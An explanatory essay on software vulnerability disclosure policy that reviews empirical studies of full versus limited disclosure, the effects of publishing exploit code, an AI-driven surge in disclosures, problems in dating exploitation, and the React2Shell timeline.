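Testing a disclosure policy requires comparing flaws disclosed in different ways. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure with limited disclosure, which in their study means that the vendor or security companies hear first. They used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic and raise an alert when something resembles an attack.

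Under full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner after the report. Attacks then spread faster from firm to firm and reached a larger share of firms. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both policies, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner.

These findings are compatible because the total doesn't depend on when attacks happen or how many firms they reach. In an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 firms use the photo viewer.

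| | Limited disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| First attack | Week 6 | Week 1 |
| Attacks per week | 25 | 50 |
| Duration | 40 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Total attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Firms attacked at least once | 40 | 50 |
| Average attacks per affected firm | 25 | 20 |

In this example, full disclosure exposes ten more firms and brings the first attack five weeks forward, without adding any attacks. The damage could still be very different. An attack in week 1, when there may be no patch, will probably succeed against any firm that uses the viewer, whereas the same attack in week 40 fails against every firm that has updated. But firms that learn of a flaw in week 1 can also start defending themselves earlier. Alerts record only attempts, so they can't show which effect is larger.

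In an LSE Business Review article on this trade-off, Ransbotham and Mitra argued that attackers give up on a flaw once attacks stop working, so an earlier end to the attacks suggests that full disclosure also sped up countermeasures. They therefore didn't conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their explanation fits the evidence that disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner, though attackers could also have moved on because an easier flaw became available.

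Finders choose how to disclose, and their choice may depend on the flaw or the vendor. For example, a researcher may publish immediately because the vendor ignored a report, and that vendor may also be slow to release a patch. Some of the apparent difference between disclosure policies may therefore come from differences between the flaws or the vendors.

An earlier paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), analyzed alerts from 960 clients of a US security company. Immediate disclosure again led to earlier attacks and slightly increased the share of firms they reached, but it slightly decreased the total number of attacks, whereas the later paper found no effect on the total. The two papers appear to use the same group of firms, so they don't independently confirm each other, but neither found that full disclosure increases the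 total.

This evidence supports a temporary delay fairly well, because withholding information seems to postpone attacks, and users can install a patch in the meantime. It is weaker support for withholding details forever, since the flaws disclosed more cautiously eventually attracted about as many attacks as the others.

The effect of full disclosure was also larger in periods when people were reporting many flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham suggested that attackers may choose these periods because security staff are overloaded. If that is right, AI models that find large numbers of flaws could make each disclosure more dangerous.

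### When disclosures more than doubled

Project Glasswing provided a test of this. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 large firms that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. It covers the six months before and the six months after the launch in April 2026.

The method, called difference-in-differences, counts only the difference between the two groups' growth rates as an effect of access. If both groups had published 20 percent more flaws after the launch, Mosk would have attributed the increase to something that affected everyone. The method assumes that the number of flaws each group published would have grown at the same rate without the project. This is plausible because the groups had followed similar trends in the months before access, and a made-up launch date one year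 earlier produced no effect.

Relative to the Chinese firms, disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120 percent, or roughly 36 more flaws per firm per month. Other tools may account for some of this increase. When Mosk allowed for the release of an earlier Anthropic model in February, the increase attributed to Mythos fell to about 63 percent. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, the increase was about 40 percent. That comparison ended in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June.

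Mosk then used catalogs kept by CISA and VulnCheck to check how many of the flaws attackers had exploited. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Much of this drop is probably due to dilution by additional published flaws rather than better security.

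The 13 firms used to publish about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7 percent, within three months. If the firms publish two thirds more flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1.0 percent, even though no attacks have been prevented. Defenders discover many zero-days by noticing an attack, whereas a model that searches code mostly finds flaws that nobody is attacking yet, so adding many of these flaws lowers the share further.

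The number of exploited flaws is therefore more informative than the share. Attackers had exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication. That was too few for a useful comparison, so Mosk compared the numbers with those of the 26 firms outside China. None of the changes was statistically significant. The ranges below follow from Mosk's estimates and standard errors.

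| Number of exploited flaws | Estimated change | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month of publication | +11% | −54% to +164% |
| Exploited within three months | −34% | −68% to +38% |
| Already exploited when published | −29% | −73% to +84% |
| First exploited after publication, within three months | −20% | −78% to +191% |

Mosk concludes that the numbers rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. This is true of the three-month total but not of flaws first exploited after publication, where the range includes almost a tripling. Attacks on these flaws are the ones that disclosure is most likely to cause. Only five of the Glasswing firms' flaws from the launch period fall into this group. With so few firms and attacks, even these wide ranges may be too narrow.

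The three-month total counts against the idea that exploited flaws increase in proportion to disclosures, because the Glasswing firms' disclosures had risen by two thirds or more, above the 38 percent at the top of the range. The number of flaws with public exploit code grew roughly in step with disclosures, but the number exploited didn't detectably rise. Mosk suggests this is because attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws.

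There was also no sign that attackers took advantage of the busy period, although Mitra and Ransbotham's finding suggests they would. But the two studies cover different kinds of disclosure. The Glasswing firms mostly published flaws in their own products, usually with a fix, while Mitra and Ransbotham found the effect for flaws that finders had disclosed in full. The comparison of exploited flaws also covers only those published by the end of May, less than two months after the launch.

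Attackers didn't have access to Mythos during the study, so the results may not hold once they have comparable models. Mosk expects the outcome will then depend on the relative abilities of attackers and defenders. Mosk also couldn't observe when users installed the patches.

### When an attack happened and when someone noticed it

All of these studies require knowing whether an attack came before or after disclosure. Usually the only available date is when a defender noticed or reported the attack, which can be much later than the attack itself.

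| Record | What its date means | Attacks from before disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Stored honeypot traffic | When the traffic arrived | Researchers can find them later, if the attackers happened to target a honeypot |
| Antivirus data | When someone downloaded a file, or when the software detected it | Researchers can find them if they later identify the same file as malicious |
| Intrusion alerts | When the system recognized an attack | Often missing, because the system may not know what to look for |
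| Catalogs of exploited flaws | When someone reported or listed the exploitation | Often appear with a later date |

In Mosk's data, the first evidence of an attack on exploited flaws in Chinese firms' products appeared a median of 175 days after publication. For the Glasswing firms, the median was the day of publication. Differences in monitoring may explain part of this gap. Many of the Chinese flaws were in routers and cameras, which often have nobody watching for attacks, while some Glasswing firms have their own teams looking for them.

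For flaws published before April 2026, the catalogs showed exploitation within 90 days for 0.6 percent of the Chinese firms' flaws and 1.8 percent of the Glasswing firms'. By late October, the figures were 1.6 and 2.4 percent. A study that stopped at 90 days would find that the Glasswing firms' flaws were three times as likely to be exploited, but by late October the ratio was about one and a half. Difference-in-differences removes such a gap only if it stays constant, so the measured effect on attacks will be wrong if firms with better AI tools also notice attacks sooner.

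*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined the quality of such dates. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, combined public vulnerability records, vendors' advisories, several catalogs and reports of attacks. For each flaw, their software picks the earliest evidence that attackers had exploited it and keeps a link to the source.

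In a first run on 28 October 2026, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had exploitation dates for 5,620 flaws. For 2,225 of these, or 40 percent, the evidence was an entry in Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code. The program that collected the entries had recorded every published exploit as a real attack. After Bonhomme and Dulaunoy reclassified these entries as proofs of concept, 3,574 flaws still had evidence of exploitation, and the number apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

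This error made the publication of exploit code look like an attack, so attackers seemed to have used hundreds of flaws before anyone disclosed them. That would have seriously distorted any conclusion about withholding exploits, because a reader could have inferred that secrecy rarely protects anyone.

Another error, harder to spot, came from the Previdian catalog, which gave 375 flaws a listing date that matched the publication time of their CVE records to the second. Small differences between timestamps made some of these flaws look as if attackers had used them a fraction of a second before disclosure. Counting these dates as real would have raised the number of flaws exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157 in the final data.

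Even the corrected dates are mostly late. Of the 3,756 exploitation dates in the final data, 2,401 are the day a catalog listed the flaw, and only 875 are the day a honeypot or similar system first detected exploitation. CISA's catalog listed 287 flaws on its first day in November 2021, and attackers had presumably been using some of them for years. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded days when a catalog added flaws in bulk and found a median of 298 days between disclosure and evidence of exploitation, which can't be a good estimate of how long attackers take. In Bilge and Dumitras's antivirus data, exploits for 42 percent of the exploited flaws appeared within 30 days of disclosure.

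Mosk's study avoids the Exploit-DB error by keeping published exploits separate from attacks. It uses VulnCheck's date for the first public report of exploitation, which is better than a listing date but may still be later than the first attack.

Late detection can make disclosure look more dangerous than it is. If attackers start using a flaw in January, the vendor discloses it in June and someone notices the attacks in July, the attacks appear to have started after disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras discovered 11 such zero-days, where nobody had known that the attacks began before the flaws became public.

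Very fast attacks cause the opposite error. Mosk counts a flaw as a zero-day if the first evidence of exploitation dates from the day of publication or earlier. If someone uses an AI model to turn a patch into an exploit within hours and attacks the same day, this method would count the flaw as a zero-day even though the attacker learned of it from the patch. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy leave the order of two same-day events open unless they have exact times for both.

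## What publishing exploit code adds, for attackers and for defenders

Graded disclosure usually withholds only the exploit code, so the value of withholding depends on what that code adds to a description and a patch. Flaws with public exploit code attract far more attacks than other flaws. Much of that difference could exist even if no attacker copied the code, because researchers and attackers are interested in the same flaws. Defenders also use exploit code, mainly to test their systems and recognize attacks.

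### The Kenna and Cyentia studies

Kenna Security sold software that helped companies decide which flaws to fix first. It commissioned a series of studies from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, and supplied much of the data. Two of the studies examine what happens when exploit code becomes public before the patch.

The earlier one, the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6*, follows 473 exploited flaws out of more than 18,000 published in 2019. Attacks on three quarters of the 473 reached fewer than one organization in 11,000 within six months, and attacks on only about 6 percent reached one in a hundred.

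For each flaw, the analysts plotted how attacks spread from the first organization to the last, measuring time from the patch's release. Attacks came 47 days earlier on average for flaws whose exploit code appeared before the patch than for flaws whose code appeared after it. When the patch came first, defenders' repairs were ahead of the spread of attacks for about 8 of the 15 months, compared with only 3 when the exploit code came first.

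The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) repeats the comparison using 59,695 flaws published between 2017 and 2020 and repair records from nearly 500 organizations. This time, attacks came 98 days earlier on average when the code preceded the patch. The gap between the two groups widens over time, and the later study followed attacks for longer, so the larger figure doesn't mean early code had become twice as harmful.

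Organizations also repaired flaws more slowly when exploit code came out before the patch. In the first year, the average repair took 63 days, compared with 53 when the patch came first, and repairing half of the affected computers took 112 days, compared with 97. Detection signatures, the patterns security products use to recognize an attack, also came out more slowly.

A separate comparison is based only on whether exploit code ever became public, without regard to the patch. Among exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, spread over six times as many organizations. For flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer, those with public code had nearly 30 times as much activity.

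The Cyentia Institute concluded that releasing exploits before patches "ultimately helps attackers more than it helps defenders", and suggested the same might be true of releasing them at all. It recommended a longer wait between patch and exploit, and praised Project Zero's then-new 90+30 rule. But neither study compares releasing code on the day of the patch with releasing it a month later, which is the choice soak time involves.

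### Late patches can look like early attacks

Some of the 98 days may come from measuring attacks from the patch date rather than from disclosure. Suppose attackers start using the photo viewer's flaw 30 days after it becomes public. If the patch comes out on the day of disclosure, the attacks start 30 days after the patch. If instead someone publishes the flaw with exploit code and the vendor needs 60 days to release a patch, the attacks start 30 days before the patch. The measured shift is 60 days, although the attackers took 30 days in both cases.

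The shift still matters to users, who in the second case spend a month under attack with no patch to install. But it doesn't show that the code made attackers faster, because choosing flaws whose code came out before the patch also selects for late patches.

A late patch may also explain the slower repairs in Volume 7, which measures repair time from when the CVE record appears and so includes any wait for a patch. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Volume 6 measured from the patch's release and still found slower repairs when the exploit code came first.

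Volume 7 also dismisses the argument that early code makes vendors release patches sooner. But its evidence is about how quickly organizations install patches, not how quickly vendors release them, so it does not refute the earlier finding that disclosure speeds vendors up.

### Attackers and researchers choose the same flaws

The 15-fold difference has another weakness. Researchers don't choose at random which flaws to write exploits for. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026), in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and found a dedicated repository for 1.4 percent of low-severity flaws and 7.5 percent of critical ones. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, found the same tendency in a larger collection. They also found PoCs for 44 percent of code injection flaws,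 which are often easy to exploit and do serious damage, but for only 10 percent of flaws that let a program read beyond its allotted memory.

Attackers presumably like easy and damaging flaws too. The proportions in Volume 7, converted here to 1,000 flaws, show more clearly how much this could matter.

| | Flaws | Exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| With public exploit code | 65 | 13 | 20% |
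| Without public exploit code | 935 | 24 | 2.6% |

Flaws with public code were almost eight times as likely to be exploited, but the same gap could appear even if attackers never looked at published code. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flaws, 100 are attractive, and attackers exploit 26 of these and 11 of the other 900. Researchers publish code for 50 of the attractive flaws and 15 of the others, without knowing which ones attackers will use. On average, 13 of the 65 flaws with code and 24 of the 935 without it will be exploited, the same numbers as in the table.

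The example shows that the table is compatible with published code having no effect. It doesn't show that published code is harmless, because its assumptions are invented. The analysts tried to make the groups more alike by looking only at flaws that allow remote control, and the difference in activity grew. But even among these flaws, one in a widely used mail server is a better target than one in a program that hardly anyone runs.

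### Code that follows attacks

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before exploit code for it becomes public. In Volume 6, this happened with 21 percent of the flaws. That figure includes only detected cases, so the true share is probably higher.

ProxyLogon, a well-known flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server, was attacked before exploit code for it was public. Help Net Security's *Is it OK to publish PoC exploits for vulnerabilities and patches?* recounts that the security company Volexity noticed attacks in early January 2021. Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, and a public proof of concept (PoC) came after that. A comparison of total attacks on flaws with and without public code would count ProxyLogon among those with code, including the attacks that happened before the code was published.

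Published exploit code can itself come from attacks. Spring4Shell is a flaw in a popular framework for Java programs. Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that its first proof-of-concept exploit, from March 2022, most likely came from samples of an attack tool already in circulation.

Attacks on a flaw can lead someone to publish exploit code, and the published code can lead to more attacks. *Expected Exploitability* (2021), a paper on predicting which flaws will get working exploits, cites a 2018 case involving Internet Explorer. Attackers were already using the flaw when somebody published a PoC, which the makers of RIG, a ready-made kit for criminals, then adopted. Publication seems to have brought in new attackers.

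### Code that makes attacks visible

Public code may also help defenders detect attacks they would otherwise miss, because the people who write detection signatures can see from it exactly what to look for. Security teams also run public exploits against their own networks, and Volume 6 acknowledges that sensors record some of these tests as attacks. Both effects would inflate the 15-fold difference.

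A Cyentia Institute researcher raised this possibility soon after Volume 6 came out, in *I Once Called Vuln Researchers NVPs; Are They MVPs Instead?* The researcher admitted coining the insult "Narcissistic Vulnerability Pimps" in 2010 for people who publish flaws carelessly, but was less sure after seeing the new data. If the 47-day shift reflected earlier detection, people who published exploits had been revealing attacks that were already happening.

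Volume 7 tests this idea by looking at the day a signature became available. Sensors detected attacks on that day for 17 percent of exploited flaws, which suggests that attackers had already started. The analysts played this down because that day accounted for less than 0.2 percent of all detections. But they tracked detections for two years, and a steady rate of attacks would put only about 0.14 percent of them on any one day. The low figure is therefore not evidence that attacks started only after the signature became available.

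In the paper's other, better test, signatures came out later when exploit code was published before the patch, so faster signatures probably don't explain why attacks seemed to start sooner.

| Finding | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Attacks 47 or 98 days earlier when code preceded the patch | The patch was late; somebody published the code because attacks had begun |
| 15 times the activity when code was public | Attackers and researchers chose the same flaws; sensors missed more attacks on the other flaws; heavy attacks led someone to publish |
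| Repairs in 63 days instead of 53 | The patch was late |
| Slower detection signatures | Security companies had no advance notice of the flaw |

Kenna Security says in *How a Private Dust-Up Over Publicizing Exploits Became Very Public* that disclosing exploit code "triggered a massive volume of exploitation", and that flaws with public code account for about 85 percent of attack volume. This account is more confident than the data allow, because the 85 percent figure is a correlation and the claim that disclosure triggered exploitation is one interpretation of it. Kenna also had a commercial interest in the subject, since its product ranked flaws partly by whether exploit code existed.

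Published code certainly helps some attackers. Some of the worms Culp described contained code copied from published exploits, and SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, a commentary in favor of publication, concedes that attackers used a public PoC for the React2Shell flaw within hours. Nobody has measured the size of this effect well. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure made attacks happen sooner but didn't increase their total number, which suggests that the effect is much smaller than a factor of 15, although their study didn't isolate exploit code. A convincing test would randomize the release date of each exploit, using only flaws that already have a patch.

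### Before the patch or after it

Exploit code is more dangerous when released before a patch, because users can't yet fix the flaw. Code released after the patch saves attackers less work and endangers only those who haven't updated. In Volume 6, organizations took about a month after the patch to fix half of their vulnerable computers, and about five months to fix 80 percent. If that is typical, about half of vulnerable computers would be fixed before the code came out if its release were delayed until 30 days after the patch.

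The delay also works only if nobody else publishes an exploit in the meantime, and somebody often does. Of the flaws in Volume 6 that ever got public exploit code, two thirds already had it a month after the patch. An older study by Householder and colleagues, summarized by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws. Half of it appeared within two days, but a few very late exploits raised the average to 91 days.

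Akhoundali and colleagues found that the median time between a flaw's CVE record and the first exploit on GitHub fell from six days in 2023 and 2024 to one day in 2025. For 1,603 flaws, the exploit appeared before the record. That doesn't always mean it came before the patch, because records can be published late. For example, the Linux company Red Hat disclosed a serious flaw on 25 January 2022, and 68 GitHub repositories about it had appeared by the time the official record was published three days later.

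### What defenders do with exploit code

Rapid7's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* argues for publishing exploit code on the grounds that criminals would have these capabilities anyway, and that defenders need them to decide which flaws are urgent, write detection rules and check whether their other protections work. Rapid7 is a security company that maintains Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits for testing. It has a commercial interest in publication because new exploits make its testing tools more useful.

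Rapid7's policy follows from this view. It normally publishes 60 days after reporting a flaw to the vendor, with enough technical detail to demonstrate it. If a patch comes out sooner, Rapid7 aims to publish within 24 hours. If Rapid7 had found the photo viewer's flaw and a patch came out on 21 March, it would aim to publish full details by 22 March, about a month earlier than under Anthropic's rule. For a flaw already under attack, it aims to publish about 72 hours after discovery, whether or not a patch exists.

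Rapid7 makes an exception for flaws that directly threaten health and safety, such as those in medical devices, and waits 30 days after the patch before giving details. In doing so, Rapid7 concedes that waiting can protect people. Its disagreement with Project Zero's old rule is therefore about which flaws are dangerous enough to justify a delay.

JetBrains, which makes the software development tool TeamCity, objected to this policy in March 2024. According to Synack's *Rapid7 vs JetBrains*, JetBrains declined to coordinate its disclosure with Rapid7 because it believed publishing all the details alongside a fix would let anyone attack customers who hadn't updated. When Rapid7 published the details anyway, JetBrains accused it of giving attackers more opportunity. Rapid7's policy is aimed at vendors that release a patch without announcing the flaw, since their customers may not realize the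 update is urgent.

The security company LevelBlue takes a position in between. It may hold back a PoC for up to two weeks after disclosing a critical flaw, but it considers releasing the PoC an essential part of the process. Some object that public exploits arm unskilled attackers. LevelBlue responds by citing "HD Moore's Law", the idea that casual attackers become more capable as Metasploit improves, which is named after Metasploit's creator. On this view, an organization that can't withstand a public exploit was already in trouble. That may be fair to a large bank, but it is less fair to a small business with no security staff.

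*Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, from Johannes Kepler University's Institute of Networks and Security, also supports releasing PoCs from a defender's point of view, once everyone involved has had reasonable time to patch.

Running a PoC before and after installing a patch is a better check than reading the version number, because a patch may be incomplete or may not have installed properly. But a PoC that only causes a crash is usually enough for this, so the need to test patches is a stronger reason to publish a harmless demonstration than to publish a finished attack.

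Public exploit code can also lead to corrections in official records. Akhoundali and colleagues noticed that an exploit on GitHub was unusually popular even though the flaw's CVE record was marked "rejected", meaning defenders should ignore it. A few days later, someone leaked the chats of the ransomware group Black Basta, which mentioned the flaw. The record's status changed to "published" in March 2025.

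### Turning exploits into detection rules

The best measurements of a benefit to defenders concern detection. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 flaws with public PoCs, mostly in web applications. Three widely used public collections had a detection rule for 37 of them. For 33 of those 37, the PoC was published before the first rule, by a median of 22 days.

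They then built a program called Encore that turns a PoC into detection rules without running it. An exploit for a web application has to contain the address it attacks and the data it sends, and these leave traces in the target's logs. Encore reads the PoC, identifies which of its actions the target would log, and writes a rule to detect them. This typically takes less than a second.

Shoaib and colleagues tested the rules on recorded attacks that used other people's exploit code. Encore's rules detected attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws, compared with 32 for rules from the security company Splunk. For 12 of those 43, Encore's rules recognized the attack itself and raised no false alarms in 27,081 legitimate or automated test requests. For the other 31, they could only flag traffic to the vulnerable part of an application. Such rules flagged harmless requests thousands of times, so an analyst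 would still have to check the results.

A description of the flaw would not have been enough to produce the rules, because only five of their 136 specific values, such as file names and web addresses, appeared in the official descriptions. Withholding the exploit therefore removes most of the information this method needs.

The 22 days are less clear evidence. Shoaib and colleagues chose flaws that had a PoC and counted only public rules, but some security companies get private notice and write their own rules. During those 22 days, attackers also had an exploit that no public rule could detect. Encore could shorten that period, but only for defenders who use it or something similar as soon as the PoC appears.

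A finder could also share the exploit privately with security companies, or publish a detection rule instead of the exploit. Private sharing risks leaks, as Microsoft's experience suggests. Publishing a detection rule reveals part of the attack, because a precise rule contains the same addresses and data as the exploit.

### Many public exploits don't work at first

Exploit code is useful to attackers or defenders only if it works. Dang and colleagues asked ten people with at least three years' experience in security to reproduce 150 flaws from public proof-of-concept (PoC) reports. Two groups each tried all 150 and compared their results.

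The participants reproduced 42 of the 150 flaws, or 28 percent, by following the reports. They reproduced another 76 with extra effort and never managed to reproduce the other 32. The extra effort mostly meant filling gaps in the reports. For 27 flaws, the participants combined several reports about the same flaw. For 37, they used a language model, such as a version of GPT-4o, to supply missing details like the right operating system. Models also helped diagnose errors in nine cases and rewrite outdated code in three.

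The study also gives a rough idea of what code adds to written instructions.

| Form of the PoC | Worked directly | Worked after extra effort | Never worked | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code to run | 34 of 83 | 45 | 4 | 3 hours |
| Steps to follow or input to enter | 8 of 67 | 31 | 28 | 5.5 hours |

Participants eventually succeeded for 95 percent of the flaws that came with code and 58 percent of those that didn't. These were different flaws, so the code may not be responsible for the whole difference. When the instructions did work, the missing code seems to have delayed an experienced person by a few hours rather than weeks.

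The 28 percent figure probably understates how useful PoCs are to attackers. In 22 of the 32 complete failures, the problem was setting up the vulnerable software, for example because the old version was no longer available. An attacker whose target already runs that version has less need to set it up. But reproducing a flaw may only mean causing a crash, and a real attack can take much more work.

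Some published exploits are also fake. Shoaib and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2.5 percent of more than 20,000 GitHub repositories with proof-of-concept exploits are probably malicious, so a defender who downloads one to test a system may infect it.

### Public code as a predictor of attacks

Companies can't fix every flaw at once, so many rely on forecasts of which ones attackers will use. The best-known is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), from FIRST, an international association of security teams. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Its inputs include the flaw's age, its vendor, words in its description, online mentions and public exploit code.

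Version 5 of EPSS came out in June 2026. Empirical Security, whose team helped create EPSS, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that the new version scored 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above others, up from 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect forecast 1. Part of the work went into recognizing and classifying published exploit code, but the company doesn't say how much of the gain came from that.

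EPSS now also uses a version of a measure that Akhoundali and colleagues developed. They counted the GitHub users who had created, copied or bookmarked a repository about each flaw, and compared the counts with catalogs of exploited flaws. The shares below are calculated from their figures.

| GitHub activity | Flaws | Known to be exploited |
|---|---|---|
| No exploit repository | About 325,000 | 1% |
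| At least one repository | 7,978 | 18% |
| At least 12 interested users | 2,012 | 43% |

Public code is a good warning sign, and popular code is a better one, but about 70 percent of the exploited flaws had no such repository. Mosk calls public exploit code and actual attacks "only loosely linked", since many published exploits go unused and many attacks rely on unpublished code. Forecasts might improve if they accounted for whether the code works. *FORGE* (2026) points out that EPSS uses the existence of exploit code as a main input without itself checking that the code works.

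Akhoundali and colleagues argue that their measure of interest on GitHub predicts attacks and doesn't just reflect them. For flaws in CISA's catalog, the busiest 30 days on GitHub before the listing involved 176 users on average, compared with 14 in the busiest 30 days after it. But CISA often lists a flaw well after attacks begin, so the earlier interest could still be a reaction to news of the attacks.

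Published exploit code would be an excellent predictor of attacks even if attackers ignored it, because it marks the flaws they find attractive. But someone deciding whether to publish an exploit needs to know how publication would change the number of attacks on that flaw, which EPSS isn't designed to estimate.

If nobody publishes exploit code for the photo viewer's flaw, its EPSS forecast will probably also be lower, and companies that rank repairs by that score may fix it later. If attackers can write the exploit themselves in the meantime, those companies will be more exposed than the score indicates.

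## How quickly withheld exploits are reconstructed

Withholding an exploit protects users only until somebody else writes one. Somebody did so in about 30 hours for React2Shell, a severe flaw in website software that Meta disclosed in December 2025. AI models can now often reproduce a flaw within minutes when given its patch, though building a full attack usually takes them longer. Withholding an exploit for 30 days adds little protection if others rebuild it in a day or two, because few organizations install patches within that day or two.

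### What a patch gives away

Comparing the photo viewer's old and new versions shows where the mistake was and what kind of picture triggers it, which is most of what a crash-only proof of concept contains. The comparison doesn't show how to use the overflowing caption to take control of the program, so an attacker has to work that out or adapt a method from an earlier attack on similar software.

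Brumley and colleagues automated the first part of this work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008). Their software compared patched and unpatched versions of five Microsoft programs to find checks the patch had added. It then worked out an input that the new version would reject but the old one would accept. For each of the five programs, it produced an input that triggered the flaw. The researchers called these inputs exploits, though some only crashed the target.

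Microsoft released its updates gradually, so some computers could receive a patch well before others. An attacker who got the patch early and automatically derived an exploit from it could attack everyone still waiting. Withholding proof-of-concept code would not have helped those users, because the attacker didn't need it.

The method suits patches that add a missing check. It is harder to apply when the vendor redesigns the faulty code or fixes several things at once. Advisories, programmers' notes on open-source changes and published detection rules can then supply details that the patch doesn't make clear, and a finder who withholds the exploit controls none of these.

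### React2Shell

React, which Meta developed, is one of the most popular tools for building websites. A newer feature runs parts of a page on the website's server, but it accepted some data from visitors without checking it properly. This flaw let an attacker take over the server with one web request and no password, and it received the maximum severity score of 10.

Lachlan Davidson found the React2Shell vulnerability with help from a friend, Sylvie, who later published an account of the two weeks. According to that account, Davidson had spent well over 100 hours on the problem before the exploit worked, and Sylvie had spent about 36. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, dates the private report to 29 November and the public advisory and patch to 3 December. Those four days are very short compared with the 30 to 90 days that finders usually allow.

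Meta and Vercel, the company behind the React-based framework Next.js, used those four days to brief hosting companies and the makers of web application firewalls. These firewalls filter out suspicious requests before they reach a website, so many sites had some protection before they installed the patch. Davidson withheld the exploit from everyone else, saying, "We're giving people time to patch." Sylvie had posted a hash of it online before the disclosure, so the two could later prove they'd had it.

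Anyone could read the patch, but it didn't make the attack obvious. Miggo's *Red Herrings and AI Slop* describes researchers pursuing suspicious-looking parts of the patch that turned out to be distractions. Others published proofs of concept that ran only because they imitated a server's internal behavior instead of attacking a real server.

At 03:25 UTC on 4 December, about 12 hours after the disclosure, Davidson warned that many circulating PoCs were not genuine. They worked only if a site's developers had deliberately let visitors run dangerous commands, which would be unsafe even without a flaw in React. In *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, Baines (2025) describes this first wave as almost entirely useless code written by AI. VulnCheck, where Baines works, reviews public exploits by hand. By noon on 10 December, it had accepted 128 React2Shell exploits from GitHub and rejected 127.

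About 30 hours after the disclosure, a researcher known as maple3142 published a working exploit. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed it at 4:30 p.m. Eastern time on 4 December. Davidson released the original PoCs several hours later. By 5 December Metasploit had a module for the flaw, so anyone could attack it with a packaged tool.

The thirty-hour estimate may be slightly too long. VulnCheck's database dates one repository that it accepted to 11:49 UTC on 4 December, about nine hours before maple3142's release. Baines doesn't say whether the repository had a working exploit by then or only later.

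The finders' lead lasted longer than they had expected, but Sylvie thinks it would have lasted much longer if Amazon had not published its firewall rules. Several people working alongside maple3142 told Sylvie that the rules gave them a big clue to making the exploit work. This account is second-hand, and nobody knows how long the exploit would have taken without the rules. But it fits the earlier point that a precise detection rule contains part of the attack. Sharing the rules privately with firewall companies protected websites, but publishing them seems to have helped people outside those companies rebuild the exploit.

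### When the attacks began

Attackers started trying to exploit the vulnerability before a working exploit was public. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* (2025) reports scanning and exploitation attempts within hours of the disclosure, some from addresses linked to Asian hacking groups. Paganini (2025), in *AWS*, relays a similar finding from Amazon Web Services (AWS) about groups linked to China.

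Most of these early attempts probably failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* (2025) cites AWS as saying that many attackers were using public PoCs that don't work against real websites. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, also saw attack traffic follow the release of each PoC, starting with one that didn't work. Cloudflare's firewall rules matched 582 million requests between 3 and 11 December, but a match shows only that a request resembled an attack.

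Some of the early traffic wasn't hostile. As soon as the advisory came out, Davidson and Sylvie began trying their own exploit on companies that pay researchers to report flaws. Microsoft found that most of the successful exploits it detected came from red teams, the security staff who test systems with the owner's permission.

The first known break-ins by real attackers came after the working PoC. Wiz, a cloud security company, identified victims from 06:00 UTC on 5 December. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer incident response center, JPCERT/CC, dates the first break-in on one Japanese server to 06:52. *React2Shell and What Our Canaries See* (Baines, 2025) reports that VulnCheck's decoy servers received their first React2Shell payload at about 10:00. Godinho's *CVE-2025-55182*, for the security company Bitsight, similarly reports that attackers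 looked for vulnerable sites on 4 December and attacked them on 5 December.

The table counts hours from 15:00 UTC on 3 December, when Meta had planned to publish the advisory.

| Time (UTC) | Hours after disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December, 03:25 | 12 | Davidson warns about fake PoCs |
| 4 December, about 21:00 | 30 | maple3142 publishes a working exploit |
| 4 December, about 23:00 | 32 | Datadog sees sustained attack traffic begin |
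| 5 December, 06:00 | 39 | Earliest victims identified by Wiz |
| 5 December, 06:52 | 40 | Attackers break into the Japanese server |
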